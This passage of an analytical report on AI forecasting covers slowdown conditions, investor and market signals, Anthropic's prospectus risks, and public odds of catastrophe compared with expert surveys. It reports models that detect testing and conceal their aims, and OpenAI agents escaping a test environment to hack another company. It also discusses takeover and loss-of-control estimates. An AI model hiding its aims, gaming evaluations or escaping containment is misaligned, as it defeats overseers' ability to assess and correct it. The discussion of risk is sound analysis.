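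None of these agreements limits how capable AI can become or how quickly companies can develop it, so they give forecasters little reason to change their predicted dates. On the same trip, Trump told Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Castillo and Kurtenbach note in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) that the US also continued its efforts to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

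An effective limit would also need a way to detect cheating. The Horinger study is mildly encouraging because outsiders found the site's cooling equipment in satellite images. But their estimate of its computing power had a wide range, and satellite images can't show improvements in training methods.

A binding limit by the end of 2027 therefore looks unlikely. Later years are much harder to forecast, because a serious accident could change both governments' positions within weeks.

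### How to read "no deliberate slowdown"

Readers have to allow for the chance of a slowdown when they turn a forecast that assumes none into an overall forecast. They cannot just multiply the forecast by the chance of no slowdown, because a slowdown is more likely if progress is fast enough to frighten people.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI is on a fast path that would reach some milestone by the end of 2027, and a 40% chance that it is on a slower path that would not. Suppose also that a slowdown would always prevent the milestone, and that its chance is 40% on the fast path and 5% on the slow one. The chance of reaching the milestone is then 60% × 60%, or 36%. The overall chance of a slowdown is 26%, but multiplying 60% by the remaining 74% gives 44%, which is too high because slowdowns happen mostly when the milestone is close.

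The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. If governments halt development in early 2027, the forecast for that year will be neither right nor wrong. If companies delay a few models by several months, forecasters and critics may disagree about whether the delay was "substantial". A condition that anyone could check, such as a legal cap on training compute, would make it harder for forecasters to excuse a wrong forecast.

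Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027, but they want the condition behind that forecast to fail. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so if their warning persuades people, the system will not arrive that year.

*AI 2027* has two endings, one with a slowdown and one without. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished one first and then wrote the other because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so readers should not take the two as equally likely.

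## What investors say and what market prices imply

Market prices may be a useful check on surveys and forecasting panels because they reflect money that investors have committed and could lose if they are wrong about the future. Researchers who fill in a survey take no such risk. What investors and companies say doesn't reflect committed money either, since an investor can say anything in an interview and companies describe dangers to shareholders largely because the law requires it.

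### Investors' warnings

The hedge-fund manager Paul Tudor Jones gave one of the best-known warnings on CNBC on 6 May 2025. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC* reports that he cited a 10% chance that AI would kill half of humanity within 20 years. The figure came from a debate at a private technology conference where he had heard leading AI developers speak. His warning is more specific than most because it includes an event, a deadline and a probability, but it is evidence of what some technologists feared rather than an independent estimate by an investor.

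In the same interview, Jones predicted that stocks would fall to new lows even if President Trump backed down on tariffs, according to Axios' *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings about AI, tariffs* (2025). By the end of June the S&P 500 was at a record high, but one wrong forecast is little evidence about his judgement of AI.

In a later interview reported by Hedge Fund Alpha, Jones called AI the most underpriced risk. This was his own view as an investor, and it doesn't specify an event or deadline. Calling a risk underpriced also assumes that market prices can reflect it, which is doubtful for the worst catastrophes.

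At Berkshire Hathaway's annual meeting in May 2024, Warren Buffett compared AI with nuclear weapons, describing both as genies that people had let at least partly out of the bottle. He was expressing his own fear, but he said he knew little about the technology and gave no probability or date. He described the danger of fraud in the most detail, after seeing a convincing fake video of himself.

### What Anthropic told investors

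A company that sells shares to the US public for the first time must publish a prospectus that lists the risks. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

Anthropic wrote that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, weaponized it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. The warning includes no probability or timeframe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put his own P(doom) at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

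Anthropic's models now contribute to its research, and the company wrote that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic also wrote in a draft of its prospectus that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training, which it might discover only after release and a serious incident. Models may also detect when the company is testing them, which limits what it can learn about their safety. Nolan adds that Anthropic may become less able to measure how well its models' aims match its own, because the models have become better at concealing their aims.

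Anthropic has had trouble forecasting its own business too. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged underestimating how much computing power it would need. The company also warned that it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing that customers might not use.

Lawyers have good reason to include remote dangers in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over a risk that the company left out, but rarely over one that never materialised. A warning therefore shows that the company considers a catastrophe possible, but not how likely it thinks one is. *AI Risks* (2026), an article from the University of Chicago's Clark Center, which polls economists, mentions the suspicion that AI companies may also benefit from stressing how powerful their technology is before they sell shares. But legal caution does not fully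 explain the wording, because every company that goes public faces the same law, yet Mills calls Anthropic the first in modern history to go to such extremes.

### What stock markets have worried about

Stock prices have mostly responded to more ordinary fears. The Clark Center describes how these changed over about two years. At first, investors worried that AI would not work well enough to repay the money spent on it. In early 2026, they worried that it worked well enough to replace software companies' products, and those companies' shares plunged. Robeco's *Divergent* reports that shares of financial firms, property brokers, freight companies and data providers fell for similar reasons. By September, investors worried more about overvaluation, reliance on a few companies, and circular financing.

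In circular financing, companies fund their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although none of that money came from AI users. If the developer later fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

The Clark Center article presents the AI boom as large enough to endanger the whole economy, and treats this as a greater concern than losses to over-optimistic investors. In a survey described in SIFMA's *Resilient Growth Meets Rising Uncertainty* (2026), economists from the US securities industry named a fall in AI investment as the largest single threat to growth, and AI investment as the most likely source of faster growth. *Global Outlook Improves, but Debt and AI Risks Persist* reports a World Economic Forum survey in which 52% of chief economists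 expected AI-related US stocks to fall over the following year and 40% expected them to rise. In the same survey, 74% thought a sharp fall in AI valuations would affect the world economy.

A crash would not show that AI had stopped improving. Railways and the internet changed the economy even though many people who invested in them lost money. But a crash could slow AI down by cutting spending on chips. In the earlier four-year projection, effective compute reached the same level more than three years later if spending on training stopped growing.

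The fear of early 2026 is more relevant to forecasts of progress, because investors sold shares expecting AI to soon do the work of whole industries. But the Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that the center's panel of finance experts doubted that an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the value of companies with many white-collar staff.

The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports a poll of economists on whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person over ten years. The centre weighted the answers by each economist's confidence.

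| Panel | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe | 44% | 50% | 6% |

The question left "substantial" undefined, so an economist who expected growth to rise by half a percentage point could agree with one who expected it to rise tenfold. Robeco reports that in another Clark Center poll, in February 2026, nearly 60% of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate. This is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. Standard theory suggests that the effect on real interest rates would be enormous if AI were about to transform the economy.

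### The interest-rate test

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, used this theory to estimate when markets expect transformative AI. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many people save less and borrow more, lenders can charge higher interest. In its simplest form:

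real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly extinction risk + *θ* × consumption growth

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, even if they expect to be no richer. The constant *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and *θ* at 1, the formula gives these real interest rates:

| Yearly consumption growth | No extinction risk | 1% extinction risk a year |
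|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 30% | 31% | 32% |

Growth of 30% a year is a common definition of an economic explosion caused by AI. Economists usually put *θ* between 0.5 and 5, so the rate in the bottom row could be far from 31%, but even a *θ* of 0.5 gives 16%.

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong about it. In a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds and economic forecasts from 89 countries. Long-term real rates were higher where and when people expected faster growth. This supports the theory for ordinary growth but doesn't test it for growth of 30% a year, which no country in the data had.

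The test is much better at detecting expected growth than expected extinction. A yearly extinction risk of 1% amounts to 26% over 30 years, yet it raises the interest rate by only one percentage point. The 3% chance of extinction by 2100 that AI specialists gave in the 2022 tournament would raise it by about 0.04 points, which is too small to distinguish from other movements in interest rates.

Low rates are also compatible with a sizeable chance of explosive growth. Suppose growth is 2% for the next 20 years and then may jump to 30%. With the same impatience and *θ*, and no extinction risk, a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would earn:

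| Chance of the jump | Real interest rate over 30 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 11.6% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth barely changes the interest rate on the bond. The bond pays the same amount whether or not this happens, but the money would matter far less to investors whom explosive growth had made very rich, so its price depends mainly on what the payment is worth to them if growth stays normal. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth within 30 years, but only weak evidence that they consider it nearly impossible.

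### Bond yields around model releases

Economists can also watch how bonds react to news about AI. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price, so yields fall when prices rise. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US government bonds around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after.

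To see whether this could be luck, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. For ten-year bonds, random dates gave a change at least as large about 3% of the time. That rose to 12% when the calculation covered only five days on either side of each date, so the evidence from shorter periods was weak.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) extended the study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some bonds again fell by more than 0.1 points and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

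This is the opposite of what the interest-rate test predicts if faster AI progress brings faster growth or more danger. Under a simple model with *θ* at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings. Both make a bond worthless to its owner, so bond prices cannot show which one investors expect.

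These effects look too large to take literally. If each of the 30 releases had permanently lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1 percentage points, investors would have had to start with a chance of about 3% a year. The effects may wear off, or the simple model may leave out something important.

### Why growth might not raise interest rates

AI might enrich shareholders while people who rely on wages and safe savings expect to become poorer. Those people would save more, pushing interest rates down. The simple model excludes this effect because it treats the economy as one person who both owns the AI companies and buys the bonds. In a model by Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

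Andrews and Farboodi discuss two other possibilities. Wealthy people may receive most of the gains from AI and save much of them, which increases demand for safe bonds. Or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They also cite Björkegren, who found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. That would make sense if investors expected open models to spread the gains more widely, though the two kinds of release may differ in other ways.

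Uncertainty can also lower interest rates, because people save more in case things go badly. In a version of the formula that Chow and colleagues give, uncertainty lowers the rate by 8 percentage points if *θ* is 2 and the standard deviation of yearly growth is 20 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that changes in uncertainty explained the movements around releases, but uncertainty could still affect the general level of rates.

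New products also complicate the link between economic growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If growth only meant more of today's goods, a rich person in 2045 would have little use for another dollar. If AI instead produced a treatment that added decades to people's lives, they might save heavily to afford it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break this link, but not the one between extinction risk and interest rates.

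Investment data suggest higher growth expectations than bonds do. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that technology companies' spending on AI implies high expected economic growth, though with great uncertainty. The level of interest rates is a poor guide to when investors expect transformative AI, because low or falling yields have so many plausible explanations.

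### Why traders may not correct the price

If markets underestimated AI, someone who knew better should be able to profit, and their trades would make prices more accurate. Chow and colleagues suggest that such a person could borrow cheaply or bet that interest rates will rise. For example, if the real rate on a 30-year bond rises from 3% to 5%, the bond loses about 44% of its value, and someone who has bet against it makes a large profit.

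But she profits only when other investors change their minds. If the rate first falls to 2%, the bond gains about 34%, and her lenders may force her to close the bet at a loss even if she is right about AI. The bond studies suggest this risk is real, because yields tended to fall after releases that made AGI look closer.

A bet on extinction is even less attractive, because nobody could collect the winnings. The best option for someone who fears extinction is to borrow money and spend it now, since she won't have to repay it if humanity dies out. Suppose she sees a 30% chance of extinction within ten years and borrows $100 for that period at a real interest rate of 3%. She will owe $134 if humanity survives, so her expected repayment is $94. Even with a belief this extreme, she earns an average of only $6 per $100 borrowed, and she will probably be left with the debt. Few people would risk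 bankruptcy for that, so fears of extinction have little effect on interest rates.

High prices for AI shares do not show that investors think AI is safe. Suppose a share and a bond will both pay out in 2040, and a 10% chance of extinction before then makes each worth 10% less today. The share's price relative to the bond's does not change. Andrews and Farboodi show that this holds for any two assets that pay out at the same time. An investor who fears extinction still has to choose what to own in case it does not happen, and AI shares may be the best choice.

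Disasters smaller than extinction are easier to price because people survive to make and receive payments. Insurers can charge for the risk of an AI-driven cyberattack, for example. But insurance reaches its limit well short of extinction. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and potentially for "the insurance industry in the aggregate."

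## Odds of catastrophe from public figures compared with expert surveys

Market prices contain very little information about the chance of extinction, so the public mostly hears about it from well-known people who give estimates. A resignation at Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention to these estimates. Most are higher than the medians from surveys and forecasting panels, but many are also for a different event or period.

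### What insiders said in autumn 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had quit. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts had 169 million views within five days. People were already nervous because in July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

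Coxon gave no probability. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. This describes his colleagues' beliefs, and "could" is consistent with any probability above zero. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate, not fake, and said researchers continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

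Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct about AI killing all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In the same post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

The next day Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He estimated a 4% risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over the next year and a 15% risk over the next three. He thought most people could die after such a loss of control.

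Christiano thinks AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. The resulting feedback loop might produce superintelligence within about six months, and he expects people to lose control of it permanently unless alignment methods improve. He described his percentages as a way of stating his beliefs and said he had no model that produces precise or stable estimates.

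Later that month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and is now at a nonprofit, gave about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Neither man gave a time frame for his estimate.

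In November, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave the most alarming short-term estimate, a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). The estimate covers death and enslavement, but also collateral damage such as a major war.

Company leaders' figures are older and vaguer. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists 10–25% for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, 10–30% for Elon Musk and "more than 0%" for OpenAI's Sam Altman. She also lists more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote for his research institute, MIRI, forecasts extinction on the condition that researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding.

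People who dismiss the danger often give no number. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official called the September warnings a doom loop. The technology critic Paris Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that helps companies advertise their products. Lists of P(doom) figures therefore tend to leave out the people who think the risk is lowest. Surveys do include them, and in AI Impacts' 2023 survey roughly one researcher in twenty put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 0%.

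### How the numbers changed in retelling

Hubinger's "next decade" runs until September 2036. Shendruk quotes him correctly, but three paragraphs later describes his figure as a chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030". The summary of paddo's post similarly gives the period as "this decade". Both writers may have confused Hubinger's deadline with Coxon's, since Coxon had written about the end of the decade. A 10% chance within just over four years implies more than twice the yearly risk of a 10% chance within ten.

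Christiano's figures changed even more. In November, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) presented this as a point estimate in its headline, but he had only said that the risk was closer to 10% than to 1%. In terms of ratios, the midpoint between the two is about 3%, so even his September estimate of 4% would fit his description.

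He cited new evidence, including the flood of mathematical results and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up, so he had probably become more worried. But nobody can tell from the podcast remark whether his estimate had risen to 6% or 12%.

Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes Christiano as saying in a Toronto lecture, a week before the podcast came out, that an AI accident was the most likely way for most people in the room to die. Suppose cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, kills a quarter of the people who don't die from AI. For AI to be a more likely cause of death than cancer, it must kill more than 20% of the room, because a quarter of the remaining 80% is also 20%. His remark therefore implies a risk of at least roughly 20% over the rest of their lives, and doesn't suggest that all of it falls in the next year.

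Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reported that Christiano expected AI accidents to become the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months". Christiano had also said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be like a coin flip. Wilkins dropped that condition and added a deadline in his opening, where he called a coin toss perhaps the best odds available over the next year or so.

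The same article attributes Shlegeris's 20% estimate to Christiano, in almost the same words that Wennerberg had quoted from Shlegeris five days earlier. The mistake may have come from combining several reports, since *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* (Dellinger, 2026), which Wilkins cites for the lecture, also mentions other researchers who agreed with Christiano. A day later, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал also attributed the 20% estimate to Christiano in *Член ради директорів OpenAI оцінив ризик загибелі людей через ШІ за рік* (2026).

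Press reports can also change the event being forecast. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presented Christiano's statement as support for a warning of extinction. Christiano had written about losing control and thought that most people, though not necessarily everyone, could die as a result.

Zeteo reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, considered a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate, but it omitted his main caveat. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him as saying that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

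### The estimates side by side

The table compares public statements with the surveys and panels, using the original wording where possible. The last column converts each chance *p* into a constant yearly hazard rate *h*:

*h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/years)

For example, a 10% chance over ten years is equivalent to a constant annual chance of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. Dividing by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low.

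| Who and when | Event | Deadline | Condition | Chance | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Death, enslavement or severe disruption | 1 year | None stated | about 20% | 20% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | None | 15% | 5.3% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | None | Fastest possible development | about 50% | – |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | None stated | over 10% | over 1.05% |
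| Hinton, by 2025 | Extinction | 20 years | None stated | 10% | 0.5% |
| Paul Tudor Jones, investor, 2025 | Half of humanity killed | 20 years | None stated | 10% | 0.5% |
| Nanda, September 2026 | Extinction | None | None stated | at least 10% | – |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies | None | None stated | about 50% | – |
| Amodei, as listed in 2026 | P(doom) | None | None stated | 10–25% | – |
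| Musk, as listed in 2026 | P(doom) | None | None stated | 10–30% | – |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | 2100 | None | 25% | 0.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | None | 5% | 0.05% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity killed | 2100 | None | 5% | 0.07% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity killed | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% | 0.14% |
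| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | None | 3% | 0.04% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| AI forecasters (AIRO), September 2026 | At least 10% of humanity killed | 2100 | None | 12.3% | 0.18% |

The figures for groups are medians, and Jones was repeating what he had heard from AI developers.

The yearly rates run from 0.005% to 20%, a 4,000-fold range. Much of that range comes from comparing different kinds of events. Shlegeris's figure covers a war that disrupts daily life, while the superforecasters' figure covers only the deaths of nearly everyone. Among the rows about extinction alone, the range is about 200-fold, from the superforecasters' figure to Hubinger's.

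Five rows, including those for Amodei and Musk, have no yearly rate because the speaker gave no deadline. Journalists quote Amodei and Musk on the subject more often than most people, but readers can't tell from their figures how worried they are about the next five years.

### Why a constant yearly rate can mislead

A constant rate suits dangers that are roughly the same every year, such as asteroid impacts. Many people who worry about AI expect most of the danger to come during one transition, when AI first becomes far more capable than people. If that transition goes well, they think later years will be much safer, partly because well-behaved AI could help control other AI.

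Suppose two people each give a 25% chance of disaster within the next 74 years. One expects the transition, and all of the danger, within three years. The other has no idea when the transition will come and spreads the danger evenly over the whole period.

| | Next 3 years | Following 71 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger concentrated in an early transition | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Danger spread evenly | 1% | 24% | 25% |
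| Constant yearly rate of 0.4% | 1.2% | 23.8% | 25% |

The constant rate matches the second person's beliefs well, but it understates the first person's estimate of the near-term risk by a factor of more than 20. It also implies a risk in later decades that the first person doesn't believe in.

Extending a short-term estimate causes the opposite error. Christiano's 15% over three years works out to 5.3% a year. If that rate continued, the chance of losing control would reach 42% within ten years and 98% by 2100, but he has made no such forecast. The rate is not constant even within his three years, since his 4% for the first year leaves about 5.9% for each of the other two.

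His estimate also depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. On the podcast he gave it about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year unless developers slowed down. If they moved at full speed without precautions, he thought the chance of a takeover was significantly more than 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply more than a 30% chance of takeover once it exists. Someone who agreed with him about that risk but expected superintelligence in 2060 would give almost no chance of a takeover next year.

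Christiano and the safety leaders might not disagree, although his yearly rate is about 14 times theirs. One person could hold both views by expecting the danger to fall to about 0.2% a year after the transition. A 15% chance of disaster in the first three years, followed by a 12% chance over the next 71 if none has happened by then, gives a total of 25%.

### How much of the gap is real disagreement

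Hubinger and the superforecasters disagree about the chance of extinction, and this is clear without converting their estimates. His deadline is more than sixty years earlier than theirs, so his estimate would be lower if they agreed about the danger, but it is at least 26 times as high.

The superforecasters answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, so newer evidence could explain some of the gap. But in mid-2026 the experts on LEAP, a forecasting panel that began in 2025, still gave only a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. That is half of Hubinger's minimum, even though his estimate was for a more extreme event and a much earlier deadline.

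Christiano's case is less clear, because AI could take control without killing a tenth of humanity. The LEAP experts gave a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe on that scale by 2030, and he gave a 15% chance of a loss of control over a similar period. These estimates would be consistent if only one loss of control in fifty killed that many people. Christiano thinks most people could die, so he almost certainly considers the fraction much higher, and most of the gap probably reflects real disagreement.

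Part of the gap may again come from the dates of the forecasts. LEAP's experts answered in May and June, before the Hugging Face hack and most of the year's mathematical breakthroughs. In November, Christiano told his Toronto audience that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming. The AI models behind AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's website, had access to news of the summer's events, yet in September they still put the odds at only 0.47% by the end of 2030. This suggests that the news alone does not necessarily lead to Christiano's estimate, although the models may have copied older forecasts.

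Changing the event being forecast has a smaller effect. In the 2022 tournament, asking about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity instead of extinction raised the AI specialists' median estimate fourfold and the superforecasters' nearly sixfold. Even a sixfold difference explains only a small part of a gap of fiftyfold or more.

Selection accounts for much of the contrast between public statements and surveys. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so a figure such as Nanda's is ordinary among AI researchers. Hubinger is unusual in expecting so much danger within ten years.

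A journalist looking for a striking quotation will tend to choose from the more worried half. Zeteo's article collected nine researchers and executives because they had sounded the alarm. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, an AI researcher's account of that week, Lambert (2026) observes that the views of the risk that reached the general public included some of the most extreme. He thinks fear spreads because it is the simplest story to tell.

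Hubinger, Christiano and Shlegeris also all work in AI safety, which attracts people who already think the danger is great. Their arguments deserve attention because they know far more than most people about how AI systems misbehave, but the views of three people in this field don't represent expert opinion as a whole.

### Do insiders exaggerate for commercial reasons?

Critics have long suspected that warnings of extinction are advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes sceptics who see such warnings as a way to make the companies' products seem all-powerful. Shendruk adds that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and blackmail with fake images, and from the companies that profit.

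The theory does not fit Coxon well. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and told an interviewer that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He also said he was leaving the industry. But he gained enormous publicity, though Lambert thinks Coxon had no idea his posts would spread so far.

Hubinger still works at Anthropic and may own shares in it. But weeks before the company published its prospectus, he told millions of people that it had no plan for controlling the technology it was trying to build. A company trying to reassure investors would be unlikely to choose that message. His colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving. Zeteo's writers pointed out that such a promise requires no sacrifice until someone keeps it.

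The evidence mostly suggests that commercial motives did not inflate the estimates. If they had, people with shares to sell should give higher estimates than people without, but Amodei's range is 10–25% and Altman's figure is only "more than 0%", while Irving, who works at a nonprofit, gives 50%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers in industry and in universities both had medians of at least 5%, as did the other groups compared, even though university researchers have far less to gain from a high valuation of Anthropic.

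Incentives complicate this comparison. Safety nonprofits have their own reason to stress the danger, because donors who considered it small would stop funding them. Company leaders may understate their fears to avoid regulation or reassure customers. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the odds that company insiders give publicly are lower than the odds they believe.

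Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Senior staff usually own more shares, which fits the marketing theory, but they also see more of the unreleased research, which could give them better reasons to worry. His observation can't show which explanation is right, especially as nobody has published a survey of the staff.

Some critics judge sincerity by behaviour. Wilkins asks why Christiano would sit on OpenAI's board if he believed what he said, and Wennerberg finds it strange that researchers discuss the possible end of humanity in a calm, clinical tone. Christiano answers that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it acts well, and that he can help from inside. He also argues that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is much better, which would hurt OpenAI's business in the short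 run.

The companies' behaviour is harder to defend. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, and he and Altman both endorsed a slower pace. Irving summed up their idea of slowing down as "don't speed up a lot". Anthropic and OpenAI still released new models that same month, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one.

Incentives can also push private individuals towards low estimates. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers admits that he had avoided thinking hard about the subject because he feared he might come to believe the risk was large and then feel obliged to act. Many people outside the field probably have the same motive, and they lose nothing by ignoring the question.

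On balance, the evidence is strongly against the idea that individual researchers invent their fears to sell products, but it doesn't show that their estimates are accurate. People surrounded by colleagues who share a belief can sincerely become too confident in it. A company can also benefit from an employee's honest warning without having planned it.

### How much uncertainty people express

Public figures usually give a single number, and some give only one end of a range. Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Nanda's "at least 10%" are minimums, so either is consistent with a best guess of 11% or 60%. News reports tend to treat such figures as estimates of about 10%, which may understate what the speakers believe.

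Hinton has given very different figures at different times. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of extinction in the next 20 years. They also quote him as saying in April 2024, "I actually think the risk is more than 50%". The wording suggests that the lower figure was cautious advice and the higher one his personal view, but the two figures also referred to different events and deadlines. A newspaper that quotes only one of them makes his estimate seem more precise than it is.

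Expert surveys show much more uncertainty than public figures' odds do. In a 2023 survey, the middle 90% of researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment ran from 0% to 70%. Shendruk reports that in nearly every group in the 2022 tournament, individual estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0% to about 75%. Because of that spread, she considers the averages worthless, arguing that combining baseless guesses produces another baseless guess. An average does at least show where opinion is centred.

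Each forecaster may also be unsure, and a probability for a one-off event already includes that doubt. Suppose one forecaster thinks the true danger is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, and another is convinced it is about 25%. Both should answer about 25%. Suppose they then see evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the danger is 50% as it would be if the danger were 1%. The first forecaster should raise their estimate to about 38%, while the second has no reason to change theirs.

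It is useful to know how easily an estimate would change. Christiano warned in September that his estimates were not stable, and two months later he described the risk in stronger terms. Few other public figures say what would change their minds or by how much.

Some insiders do not give a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger that he did not know what his probabilities of literal extinction were, though he found the pace of development terrifying. Zeteo's copy of his post shows 506,000 views, compared with 40.2 million for Hubinger's, which gave a percentage. The percentage was not the only reason for the 80-fold difference, because Hubinger is also more senior and replied first.

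## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked, though it is too early to check the odds of catastrophe that Hubinger and Christiano gave. Since 2022, AI has usually done better on tests and earned more money than forecasters expected. Its effects on jobs and economic growth have been small, as most forecasters predicted. People in the industry made several famous predictions of much faster progress than occurred.

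### The researcher surveys of 2016 and 2022

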